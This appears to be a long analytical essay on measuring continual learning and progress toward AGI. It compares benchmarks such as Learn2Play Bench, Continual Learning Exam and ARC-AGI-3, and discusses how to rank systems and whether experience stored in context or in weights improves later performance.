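Li and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Their Learn2Play Bench has 20 text games, some with rules that contradict common sense. In one office game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. The player gets a list of possible actions and plays each game five times, or ten times for the five hardest. Ten of the games stay the same on every attempt. In the other ten, the characters or the layout change each time, but the rules don't.

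The table gives scores as a percentage of a reference score, which for most games is the best possible score. "Peak" is the best score in a series of attempts, which Li and colleagues average over three separate series for each model. Learning gain compares the last few attempts with the first few, and slope is the average improvement per attempt. OpenCode is an open-source coding harness that lets a model write files and run programs.

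| Player | Mean | Peak | Learning gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 61.0 | 80.1 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 56.1 | 76.2 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 53.8 | 74.5 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 51.1 | 72.5 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| GPT-5 Mini, OpenCode | 22.3 | 34.0 | 9.2 | 1.83 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.3 | 81.8 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
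| Best student in each game | 53.5 | 84.3 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Best three students | 50.1 | 79.1 | 18.9 | 5.54 |
| Best five students | 47.1 | 75.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| All students | 31.2 | 43.6 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

Among the eleven models in OpenCode, Opus 5.5 scored highest and Qwen 3.8 Max improved most. Wang's distinction between level, *S*(*t*), and rate of improvement, *S*′(*t*), allows for this. But Qwen's lead in learning gain is only 2.2 points, and a difference of that size could be chance, since the result for Opus 5 without memory was further from zero. The safer conclusion is that Opus 5.5 had a clear lead in level and no detectable lead in rate. Opus 5.5 also had less room to improve because it started closer to the ceiling.

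The harness mattered more than the choice among the leading models. Opus 5 in Claude Code had a higher peak than the newer Opus 5.5 in OpenCode, and a larger learning gain than Qwen. If Li and colleagues had run every model in its maker's own harness, the rankings by peak and by learning gain might both have been different.

There is good evidence that the improvement comes from experience. Three models also played in a simpler harness without memory between attempts, and their learning gains were −5.1, −0.1 and 0.3, so repetition alone doesn't make the games easier. The comparison isn't exact because Li and colleagues didn't run OpenCode with its memory wiped.

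As in Continual Learning Bench, keeping the full history worked well. It produced an average learning gain of 11.4 points across Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5 Mini, compared with 10.0 for the best method that condenses experience into lessons and less than 1 for the worst. A condensed lesson can be too broad. With one of the condensing methods, Opus 5 tried a single combination of higher-grade gems in a game about making gems, and the combination failed. Its instructions for a later attempt ruled out every combination of that kind, including ones it had never tried, and it scored 83 in each of the last three attempts.

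Games that change between attempts help to separate a learned rule from a memorised answer. In one, the player chooses dishes for a king and has to work out his tastes. In three of its five attempts, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the dishes in that position changed and the king had rejected some of them. Li and colleagues compared the changing games with versions that stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose by 4.90 points per attempt in the fixed versions but only 2.23 in the changing ones, while Opus 5's rose by 4.10 and 3.51 respectively. Much of what Sonnet 5 learned in the fixed versions must have been specific to one layout.

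### Students against agents

The best students reached a higher peak than any agent, but Li and colleagues picked them afterwards by their peak score, from the 21 to 30 students who played each game. The "best student" is therefore a combination of up to 20 different people. Choosing this way rewards luck as well as ability. If 25 equally good players had scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would typically be about 20 points above the average. The models' peak, by contrast, is an average over three series.

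The average student reached a peak of 43.6, lower than every model in OpenCode except GPT-5 Mini, and had a learning gain of 10.4, less than half that of the leading models. On this evidence, the leading agents learned these games better than a typical student and about as well as the few most successful students. The best student in each game had the steepest slope in the table but a smaller learning gain than Opus 5.5, so which of them learned faster depends on the formula used.

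Students also couldn't use code, while agents in OpenCode could write programs to work out a hidden rule. In the game where writing programs helped most, the two best students ran 40 and 17 experiments in their first attempts but none in their last. They may have felt confident or been tired of experimenting.

Li and colleagues also compared how the top three students and Opus 5 with six kinds of memory explore. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The students also repeated less of their previous sequence of actions. The students' recovery rate comes from only 13 successes in 39 cases, and the sample again included only top students, so the difference in recovery is more a lead for further research than a finding about people in general.

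### A pass rate without a control

Zhao and Tu's benchmark, *Continual Learning Exam*, comes closer to ordinary professional work. It has 120 tasks with five levels each, and a system must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, an engineer maintains an old processor design. The system first lists the bug fixes in newer versions, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design, checks its security and writes a warning for customers. A submission passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items.

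The systems kept their memories from task to task, and their weights stayed frozen. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best of the 17 combinations of model and harness, passing 42.17% of the 600 levels with one submission per level. In a separate run, systems that failed a level got a hint about which part of the checklist they had missed and could submit once more. Opus 5 then passed 47.67% of the levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. The other models included Sonnet 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max.

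A pass rate like this mixes learning with existing skill. A system that remembers nothing and has a 75% chance of passing any level it reaches would pass level 1 in 75% of the tasks, level 2 in 56%, and so on down to level 5 in 24%. Overall, it would pass 46% of the levels. With a second submission allowed, Opus 5 did better at level 1, which it passed in 86% of the tasks, but its pass rates at the other four levels were all within about three points of this hypothetical system's. Opus 5 may still have learned during the tasks, because the average checklist grows from 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5, and a system may need to learn just to keep passing the same share of the levels it reaches.

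The pass rate does rise from level to level if we count only the tasks where a system passed the previous level. In the run with a second submission, the median system passed level 2 in 55% of the tasks where it had passed level 1, and level 5 in 80% of the tasks where it had passed level 4. Zhao and colleagues rightly don't take this as proof of learning, because the tasks where a system reaches level 5 are the ones that suit it best.

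The gain from a second submission, a median of 5.33 percentage points, doesn't measure continual learning either. It combines the effect of the hint with the effect of having another try. A system with a 50% chance of passing each try would pass 75% of the levels it reached if it had two tries at each. Using a hint to correct the current work is a kind of adaptation, but it doesn't show that the hint helped with later work. Comparing first submissions in the two runs would be more informative, because any benefit there would have to come from earlier hints.

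Zhao and colleagues describe a control without memory, in which the harness would return to its initial state before each task, but they report no results for it. That control would show what a system carries from one task to another, but not from one level to the next. To test for carryover between levels, a tester can use the benchmark's option to start a system at a later level, such as level 3, with all the files it needs from levels 1 and 2. If a system that had done the first two levels itself did better at level 3 than one that started there with equally good files, its experience would be the likely reason.

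### When experience harms

*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did include a baseline without memory. It tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with five kinds of memory on 50 tasks from each of six existing benchmarks. The systems worked through each benchmark separately, through all six in order, or through a random mixture. They never received the right answers, so they had to use the outcomes of their own work to decide what to remember.

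Memory helped very little on average. The gain was 1.37 percentage points when the benchmarks were separate, 0.75 when they came in order and 0.90 when they were mixed. One point is about three of the 300 tasks. This fits the argument against chaining ordinary questions, because many of these tasks have little in common.

The average is small, but results differed widely between models. Averaged over the six benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat its baseline in 14 of 15 combinations of memory and task order, Opus 4.7 in 13, and GPT-5.4 in only 4. Yan and colleagues suggest that a weaker model fails so often that its memory fills with bad examples.

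Their detailed results don't fit this explanation well. On a set of expert academic questions, GPT-5.4 answered only 2% correctly without memory, so nearly all its experience was of failure. Yet it improved in all 15 combinations, to as much as 14.7%. On tasks that involve operating everyday apps, it started at 44.6% and got worse in all 15. GPT-5.4 also gained about as much as most other models in Continual Learning Bench when it kept its full history. Whether experience helps seems to depend on the combination of model, task and memory, and three models are too few to establish a minimum level of ability.

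Mixing subjects does the most harm to systems that put everything they have learned into the model's instructions. ACE raised scores by 2.28 points on separate benchmarks and lowered them by 1.26 on the mixture. The three methods that look up only what seems relevant to the current task all did best on the mixture.

Experience helped much more in a study whose tasks had skills in common. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields, such as law and finance, from easier to harder. After each task, the system got feedback from the evaluator and could write or revise "skills", which are instructions for its own later use. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7. Working through the tasks in sequence raised the average score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with starting afresh each time. Among tasks with a valid answer in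 both conditions, scores rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, while Opus 4.7's score in mathematics fell from 0.660 to 0.652.

Part of this improvement may come from learning the answer format rather than law or medicine. The largest gains were in healthcare, where GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on questions that require an exact match with the reference answer. A system can improve on such questions by learning from feedback how answers should be written. Learning this is useful, but a tester could exclude it from the measurement by explaining the format to the system in both conditions.

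The skills added little. Guan and colleagues ran two of the models in three fields with the history and feedback but without the ability to write skills. The models averaged 0.585, compared with 0.582 with skills and 0.469 with no experience. Skills tended to help when a task required a fixed procedure or an exact answer, and to hurt on open-ended questions. GPT-4o wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, so the size of a system's skill library is a poor measure of how much it has learned.

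### Where the learning is stored

What a system learns can persist in its context, in notes or skills outside the context, in files and programs it has made, or in its weights. Zhao and colleagues write a learner as a pair (*θ*, *s*), where *θ* is the weights and *s* is everything the harness keeps. Experience turns the pair into (*θ*′, *s*′), and the system learns if either part changes for the better. Wang's definition also allows either kind of change.

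Mirtaheri and colleagues compared the options directly in November 2026, using Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The model worked through 109 tasks in four settings, in five orders, making 16 attempts at a time. The researchers scored the first attempts at each task before the system could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

The researchers stored experience in context by giving the model records of its earlier attempts. They stored it in weights with GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the choices in the better ones more likely. The training updated a small set of additional weights. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts. The in-context results use the record-selection method that did best on average.

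| Where experience goes | Code repository | File apps | Simulated laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Where experience was stored mattered. Using context alone added 20.6 points, while using weights alone added 8.2. The extra 2.2 points from combining them could be chance, but training with GRPO raised the average by 1.1 to 6.3 points under all four ways of choosing which records to keep. The training method also mattered. SDPO, which trains the model to imitate what it would have done with hindsight, lowered the average slightly to 27.1% when used alone.

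Context and weights also changed the model's behaviour in different ways. With records of earlier attempts, the model stopped looking up things it had already found out, such as how an app's commands work, but it also stopped checking things that were new. On the last database task in one run, it submitted its answer immediately in all 16 attempts, without running any queries. Adding GRPO gradually brought the queries back across the database tasks. In the app tasks, the combined system inspected the result of its work more often before finishing, while still skipping the familiar lookups. This combination suits a system under AIKR, which doesn't have the resources to check everything and has to learn what is worth checking.

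These results come from one small model, and a larger model may use its context better or need different training. The success rates also cover only the four settings, so they don't measure whether the weight updates caused catastrophic forgetting of the model's other abilities.

The best method for choosing records kept only successful attempts and stopped adding new ones once its memory was full. It may also have done well because the settings never changed, so early successes could stay useful indefinitely. In a database like the one that changes after question 20, the same method could fill its memory before the change and have no room for anything learned afterwards.

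## From test results to a judgement about progress

In November 2026 a model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Earlier that year, the best system in Continual Learning Bench got only about a quarter of the improvement that experience could have given it. Neither result shows how close anyone is to AGI. To judge that, researchers have to decide what to compare the results with and how to combine them, and they disagree about both.

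### Ranking without a scale

Wang makes the most cautious proposal, pointing out that being able to compare two things doesn't mean being able to measure them. If one system adapts better than another in every environment, it ranks higher. If each does better in some environments, neither ranks above the other, so the ranking is a partial order. The December scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a small example. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness, but Astra appears to be ahead when both can keep their reasoning.

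Where systems are comparable, Wang would use a percentile as an "IQ". A system that is more intelligent than 80 of 100 others gets 80. If 100 better systems appear the next year, it is ahead of 80 out of 200 and its IQ falls to 40, although the system hasn't changed. Wang accepts that such a figure has only temporary value. A percentile also can't show progress by itself, because if every system improved equally, all the percentiles would stay the same. A tester who wants to show progress has to keep the old systems and rank the new ones against them.

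Wang would compare systems only if their designers had similar ideas of intelligence. On a strict reading, this rules out most commercial models. But Wang is willing to compare NARS with people and animals, which nobody designed to fit a definition, because they adapt under AIKR. By the same reasoning, a language model that learns from its notes should be comparable to the extent that it adapts, whatever its makers intended. Learn2Play Bench already has agents and students playing the same games, so counting how many students each agent outlearns would give roughly the kind of percentile Wang describes.

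Wang thinks each test adds some evidence of progress but none can settle the question alone, because every test has to use particular problems and the choice of problems biases the result. In *The Evaluation of AGI Systems*, Wang (2010) recommended combining theoretical analysis of a model's assumptions with comparisons to human intelligence. For example, if two versions of NARS are otherwise the same, the one with more rules of inference should be able to adapt in more complicated ways, and its developers can work this out before testing it. Outsiders can rarely do the same for a commercial model because they don't know enough about its design.

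Wang's approach protects against exaggerated claims, but a ranking doesn't measure the size of the gaps between ranks. It could show that this year's systems adapt better than last year's, or better than most people, but not how much further there is to go.

### The remaining gap

ARC Prize counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can, with no more experience or effort than they need. Its benchmarks track what it calls the residual gap between current AI and that standard. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can learn but leading systems can't, and when the systems catch up, it builds a new test around something they still can't do.

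Closing the gap on one test shows that a particular weakness has gone, but not how many others remain. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". After GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, the foundation called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation and repeated that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

A very low score is just as easy to misread. Suppose people can learn 1,000 kinds of task and a model can learn all but ten of them. The model would score 0% on a test of only those ten, even though it can learn 99% of what people can. ARC Prize deliberately looks for weaknesses, so the scores below 1% in March 2026 showed a gap but gave little idea of its overall size.

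The next test is ARC-AGI-4. Faisal reports that ARC Prize aims to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, and that it targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. In September the foundation was already considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

Evidence about invention is mixed so far. According to Faisal, ARC Prize attributes two recent proofs to the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests: one by OpenAI on the forced Navier-Stokes equations, and one of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. But both problems were already precisely formulated. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain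 and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

### Has ARC Prize moved the goalposts?

If a new test appears whenever machines pass the old one, it can seem that no result will ever be good enough. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the term AGI for acting as "a constantly moving goalpost".

ARC Prize can reply that it has changed its tests but not its criterion. By 2019, Chollet had defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. More than a year before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that future versions would focus on shrinking the gap between people and AI towards zero. The technical report for *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap "definitionally a moving target". TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with the co-founder Mike Knoop, mentions plans for yearly versions up to a fifth. That was in March, when the leading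 models still scored below 1%, so the plan for further tests was not a reaction to their success.

The definition also requires changing the tasks, since developers prepare for any test they have long enough to study. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that a new private set would solve some of the original puzzles' problems, but that developers could still optimise their systems for the puzzles' particular structure, which minor adjustments could not remove.

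This is a good defence of the first three versions, whose tasks at least some members of the public could solve without training. It may not work for ARC-AGI-4. Many children can make up a simple game that other people can play, which takes some invention. A test built from tasks like that would measure the same gap as before. But if the tasks called for ideas that few people ever have, most people would fail too, and ARC Prize would have raised the standard from ordinary human learning to exceptional creativity. It could avoid this by continuing to test members of the public and keeping only the tasks that some of them can solve.

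The criterion also implies a stopping point, when nobody can find a task that people learn readily and machines don't. That would be strong evidence if many groups had searched widely, but a single foundation that had searched only among games on a grid might have overlooked the remaining weaknesses.

### A profile of ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues want a fixed goal. They define an AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in how good it is at each. To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which abilities tend to go together in people's test results. They take ten broad abilities from the theory and make each worth 10 points out of 100.

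| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
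| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models. The 57% therefore describes a model from 2025 and can't be used to judge current models.

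If intelligence is defined as adaptation, the most relevant results are both models' zeros for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the lack of this ability perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI and compare it to amnesia, because the system has to relearn its situation in every interaction. Both models also scored zero on "adaptation", a small part of on-the-spot reasoning worth one point. The test is a card-sorting task in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from feedback. A system could score zero on both long-term memory storage and adaptation and still get 89%.

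Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be severely limited, so they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. If they took that literally and used the lowest of the ten scores as the total, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. The apparent progress from 27% to 57% therefore depends on adding up the scores.

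A second difficulty is that the theory comes from studies of people, whose abilities are correlated strongly enough for a few tasks to indicate a broad ability. A model may have trained on those tasks, in which case its score is weak evidence of the rest of the ability. Hendrycks and colleagues try to reduce this problem by specifying kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and by advising testers to reword questions or use similar new ones. But the profile still mostly measures skill at one moment.

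They also object to "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to make up for a missing one. Their main example is putting everything into a very long context because the model has no lasting memory. They consider this inefficient and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated material. They suggest that a real memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

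The 2026 benchmarks give this suggestion little support so far. In Continual Learning Bench, keeping the full history in context usually worked at least as well as more elaborate memories, and Mirtaheri and colleagues' small model benefited more from experience stored in context than from experience stored in weights. But those task sequences had at most 120 problems, so the results don't refute a claim about weeks of work. Some designs also fall between the two. Faisal reports that in the winning paper of the 2026 ARC Prize, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, a model has a complete record of what it saw and did and can search it with code. The record can then outgrow the context without the system losing the details.

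Under Wang's definition, a workaround counts the same as a memory, as long as past experience improves later behaviour. In a fair repeat of the memory tests, the system would therefore be able to use its usual files and notes, and testers would ask it about the address several weeks later.

### Speed of adaptation instead of generality

In February 2026 Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv proposed dropping the idea of generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that even people are not general. Evolution adapted them to a narrow range of tasks, and they don't notice how many tasks lie outside that range. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not very hard to write a program that plays far better.

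Their alternative goal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system with SAI could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They reject checklists of abilities, including the ten-part profile, because the number of possible skills has no practical limit.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, human brains are extremely general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Wang's definition favours their side, since Hassabis's argument sets aside the shortages that are essential under AIKR.

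The case for specialisation is less conclusive. With a fixed amount of computing power, a system that only folds proteins should do it better than one that also has to fold laundry. But learning one task can make another easier, and a system that faces unforeseen tasks can't specialise in them beforehand. Goldfeder and colleagues partly accept this, because they want systems to learn general knowledge before they specialise.

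Goldfeder and colleagues regard the speed of adaptation as a clear measure, but it is harder to measure than they suggest. A tester has to allow for prior knowledge, as Chollet's formula does, and needs a reference point for speed. Thirty actions is fast for one game and slow for another, so ARC-AGI-3 uses human players as the reference. Goldfeder and colleagues don't want to tie benchmarks to human performance, but they don't offer another reference.

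They leave "utility" undefined too, and consider how to define it largely separate from their argument. The choice matters a great deal for measurement, because the values a tester gives to different tasks can change which system ranks higher, as in Chollet's formula.

Still, measuring adaptation has an advantage over counting skills. If a system has quickly learned fifty new and varied tasks, there is some reason to expect it to learn another unfamiliar task, and more reason than if it could already do fifty familiar ones. In both cases, the inference depends on how well the fifty tasks represent the others the system might face.

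### Reliability in real work

An employer may care more about whether a system gets the job right than about how fast it learns. In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) argues that researchers have relied too much on artificial tasks based on their own intuitions about intelligence. Hawkins would instead judge systems by robust competence in the kinds of work people do, and borrows three methods from data science.

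**Out-of-time testing** uses only training data from before a certain date. For example, a tester could train a system on material that predates the Bitcoin white paper, give it the earlier research that the paper drew on, and see whether it can produce equally good work. Retraining a leading model this way would be extremely expensive, but a tester can get much the same protection by choosing human work that appeared after the model's training data ends. The timing matters in Owen's comparison, where two newer models that already knew about the human training method did better than the two that had to invent one.

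**Group testing** checks whether knowledge carries over to a group missing from the training data. A tester could remove all the material on one school subject in one language, then ask the system to write a textbook on that subject in that language.

**Uncertainty testing** checks whether a system recognises when it should not decide. Hawkins proposes a simulated office job with a manual whose rules occasionally conflict. When they do, the system should ask for more information or refer the matter to a manager.

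Testers can give the system more or less independence in each test. In the office job, the tester might tell the system which rules conflict and how to handle the conflict, or leave it to work out both from the manual. Recording how much help the system received makes results easier to compare, because two systems that process the same number of cases correctly may have needed very different amounts.

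Hawkins's tests protect well against memorised answers, but they mainly measure the quality of the work. A system could do every case correctly from the first day without learning anything, so a high score is poor evidence of adaptation. A system can also learn without working reliably. In Learn2Play Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 improved a great deal over repeated attempts, but its average score was 19 points below its peak, and many jobs don't allow four failed attempts before a good one. A tester could measure both adaptation and the quality of the work by running the simulated office for several weeks and changing the manual halfway through.

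### Five benchmarks against the six requirements

All these approaches depend on what the tests measure. The table compares the main benchmarks with the requirements that follow from defining intelligence as adaptation.

| Requirement | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Continual Learning Bench | Learn2Play Bench | Continual Learning Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tasks | Partly: new rules in a familiar format | Yes at launch; the format is now familiar | Mostly: hidden structure, but some public code | Yes: invented rules | Partly: resembles existing professional work |
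| Few examples | Yes, within each puzzle | Yes: none given, and extra actions cost points | Yes: 12 to 120 problems per task | Yes: five or ten attempts | Yes: one or two submissions per level |
| Score reflects improvement | No | Indirectly, through action efficiency | Yes: normalised gain | Yes: learning gain and slope | No: pass rate |
| Limited time and computation | In the competition only | In the competition only | Partly: for example, a limit on database queries | Partly: a limit on attempts | Partly: a limit on submissions |
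| Experience carries over | No | Between levels of a game | Between problems in a task | Between attempts at a game | Yes, but without a control |
| Tasks not all fixed in advance | No | No | No, though some tasks change partway | No, though half the games vary | No |

GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 supports the conclusion that a general-purpose model that keeps its reasoning can work out an unfamiliar game with exact rules, usually in fewer actions than a typical successful player. The test doesn't measure whether the model would learn equally well from noisy evidence or improve from one game to the next.

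Continual Learning Bench and Learn2Play Bench provide better evidence that a system improves because of its experience, since both compare runs with and without memory. Continual Learning Exam can't provide such evidence until someone runs its control.

The successes in the table come from different models in different harnesses, so adding them up doesn't show that AI now meets most of the requirements. GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter and Learn2Play's games in OpenCode, while the published results for Continual Learning Bench come from older models. To show that one system has all these abilities, a tester would have to run the same model in the same harness on every benchmark.

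Failures can be more decisive than successes when a claim is very broad. A single skill that most people learn easily and a system can't learn under fair test conditions would refute the claim that the system can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, while no number of games could prove it. Test conditions can make a large difference, as when OpenAI tripled low ARC-AGI-3 scores by changing two settings.

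Performance under limited time and computation is poorly tested, although the ARC Prize competitions do limit both. For ARC-AGI-2, Frieder had twelve hours on four graphics cards. None of the five benchmarks puts a system in an environment that changes while the system is computing its response.

The last requirement is the least tested. All five benchmarks use a fixed list of tasks, and even where a database or a game changes partway, the designers planned the change. ARC Prize's new versions of its benchmark help only for a while, because so many developers prepare for each one. In 2026, according to Faisal, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions to its two competitions.

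Hawkins's most independent tasks suggest one way to test openness. The tester would assign several systems the same field on the same day and ask them to find problems worth solving and solve them, so that not even the tester would know the tasks beforehand. Judges would have to compare very different pieces of work, but they could rank them without a common scale, and Wang's method requires only a ranking.
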